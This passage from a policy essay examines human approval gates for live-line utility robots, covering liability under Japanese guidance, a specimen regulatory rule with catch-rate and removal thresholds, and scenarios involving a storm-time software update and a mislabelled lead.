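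A rule that requires approval should also protect approvers who miss errors they had no fair chance to see. Good records, including the saved screen image, can protect an operator as well as incriminate one, but the utility may discipline the operator long before anyone looks at the records.

### Who pays when an approved step goes wrong

Approval can also affect who has to compensate an injured person. *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's industry ministry, METI, tries to clarify this under existing law by working through hypothetical accidents, including one type that involves autonomous mobile robots. It distinguishes AI that helps people decide from AI that people rely on instead of deciding themselves.

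Ishikawa, Hattori and Yamazaki (2026), in *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*, summarise the duties in a January draft of the guidance, so the final wording may differ:

| | AI that supports a decision | AI that makes a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that uses the AI | Exercises judgment in each case, with the same duty of care as without AI | Sets up and runs technical and organisational controls for the whole system |
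| Developer and provider | Explain what the AI does, its limits and how to use it | Take reasonably feasible design measures for safety and explain the system to users |

A robot that needs approval before it strips a wire looks like AI that supports a human's decision. If it strips the wrong wire after an operator approves, the injured person could argue that the utility failed to exercise judgment, and the manufacturer could point to the warnings in its manual. If the robot strips wires without needing approval, a court would be more likely to ask whether the utility had proper controls and whether the manufacturer could have designed a safer robot.

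A manufacturer therefore has a legal reason to add approval gates, even if they catch almost no errors. The draft guidance limits this tactic because it bases the assessment on how people actually use the AI. If a utility allows two seconds for each approval, a court might conclude that the utility was relying on the robot's decision, regardless of the manual's instructions. That outcome is uncertain because the guidance is only an interpretation of the law, and Japanese courts have decided few such cases.

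A regulator should address liability in the rule instead of leaving it to the courts. The rule can state that an approval doesn't by itself move liability from the manufacturer to the utility, or from the utility to its worker.

### A specimen rule for the live-line robot

The example rule below uses a list to decide where step approval is first required, a catch rate to test how well approval works, and a staged permit to remove the requirement.

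1. **Steps.** The robot must stop in a safe state and wait for approval before it moves an arm to the wire it has chosen, before it cuts, strips or pierces insulation, and before it connects a lead. It must also stop before any action that is not on the utility's list of actions that need no approval. One approval covers one attempt, and an approval to place a clamp includes tightening it.
2. **Lost contact.** If the robot loses contact with the approver during a step, it must follow a way out that the utility's live-line engineers chose before the job.
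3. **Approver.** The approver must be qualified to do the step by hand and must see current evidence of the wire, the lead and the work order. If a wrong connection could kill someone, a second qualified worker who can see the wire directly must also approve.
4. **Proof.** The utility must test its approvers each year with at least 40 realistic seeded errors, some of which the regulator supplies. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate must be at least 50%. The utility must also report false rejections. If the approvers miss the target, the robot may not do those steps on live lines until the utility has fixed the problem.
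5. **End of the duty.** The regulator may end the duty for one type of step when the record shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 20,000 of the robot's proposals are wrong. The record must include the proposals that people refused. Operators with the same software and similar conditions may share a record. If an error could kill someone, the duty ends only when another protection prevents the death even if the robot is wrong.
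6. **Return of the duty.** The duty returns on every robot with the same software after a harmful error or a near miss. It also returns after any change in software, tools, site or weather that the record doesn't cover.
7. **Responsibility.** An approval does not by itself transfer liability. The utility may not punish an approver for missing an error that the evidence on the screen did not reveal.

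The numbers are placeholders, and a regulator would have to set them for its own lines. With 40 seeded errors, approvers would have to catch at least 27 to pass. The approvers in the software trials would find that hard, but a standard that lets half of the errors through is not very strict for live work.

Ending the step-approval requirement for wire stripping would take about 60,000 clean strips. Twenty robots that each strip 12 wires a day could complete them in about 250 working days. One robot would need about 20 years, so a small contractor could end the requirement only by sharing a record with others. An inspector would have to check that the contractor's lines are similar to those in the record.

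### A software update before a storm

Suppose a utility has 20 robots that no longer need approval before stripping. They still need it twice per wire, before moving to the wire and before connecting the lead. If each of the twelve steps and each approval takes 20 seconds, one person can serve at most seven robots, so the utility needs three approvers.

The night before a storm, the supplier sends a security update for the camera software. Clause 6 restores the third gate, which lowers the limit to five robots per person. The utility now needs four approvers. If it has only three, it must park five robots while thousands of customers have no power.

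If the security risk is small, the utility could keep the old software until the storm has passed, but the gate would probably return anyway because the old record probably doesn't cover iced and broken lines either. That seems right, because a clean record is least reliable in conditions like storm damage. The problem is staffing, so the rule should also require a utility to have enough approvers on call to restore any gate it has removed, or to limit its fleet when it doesn't.

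### A work order that is wrong

In another case, the work order is to connect lead 14A. The robot proposes connecting the lead tagged 14A, and both workers approve. But somebody swapped two tags years ago, and this lead supplies the house next door. Connecting it electrocutes an electrician who is repairing the main panel there.

Everyone followed the rule. The robot did what the work order required, so the manufacturer will say its record is still clean. Clause 5 doesn't define a wrong proposal. The regulator should define it by the proposal's effect on the real line, whatever the work order says. Otherwise, the utility could count this connection toward the clean connections it needs to remove the gate.

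Clause 7 should protect the two workers, because nothing on the screen or the pole revealed the swap. The utility would have to explain why its records were wrong and why it sent power to a house without checking whether anyone was working there. A third approver looking at the same tag would not have helped. A safer procedure would have a worker trace the lead to the house, check that nobody is working on the wiring, and lock the main switch off before the robot connects the lead.
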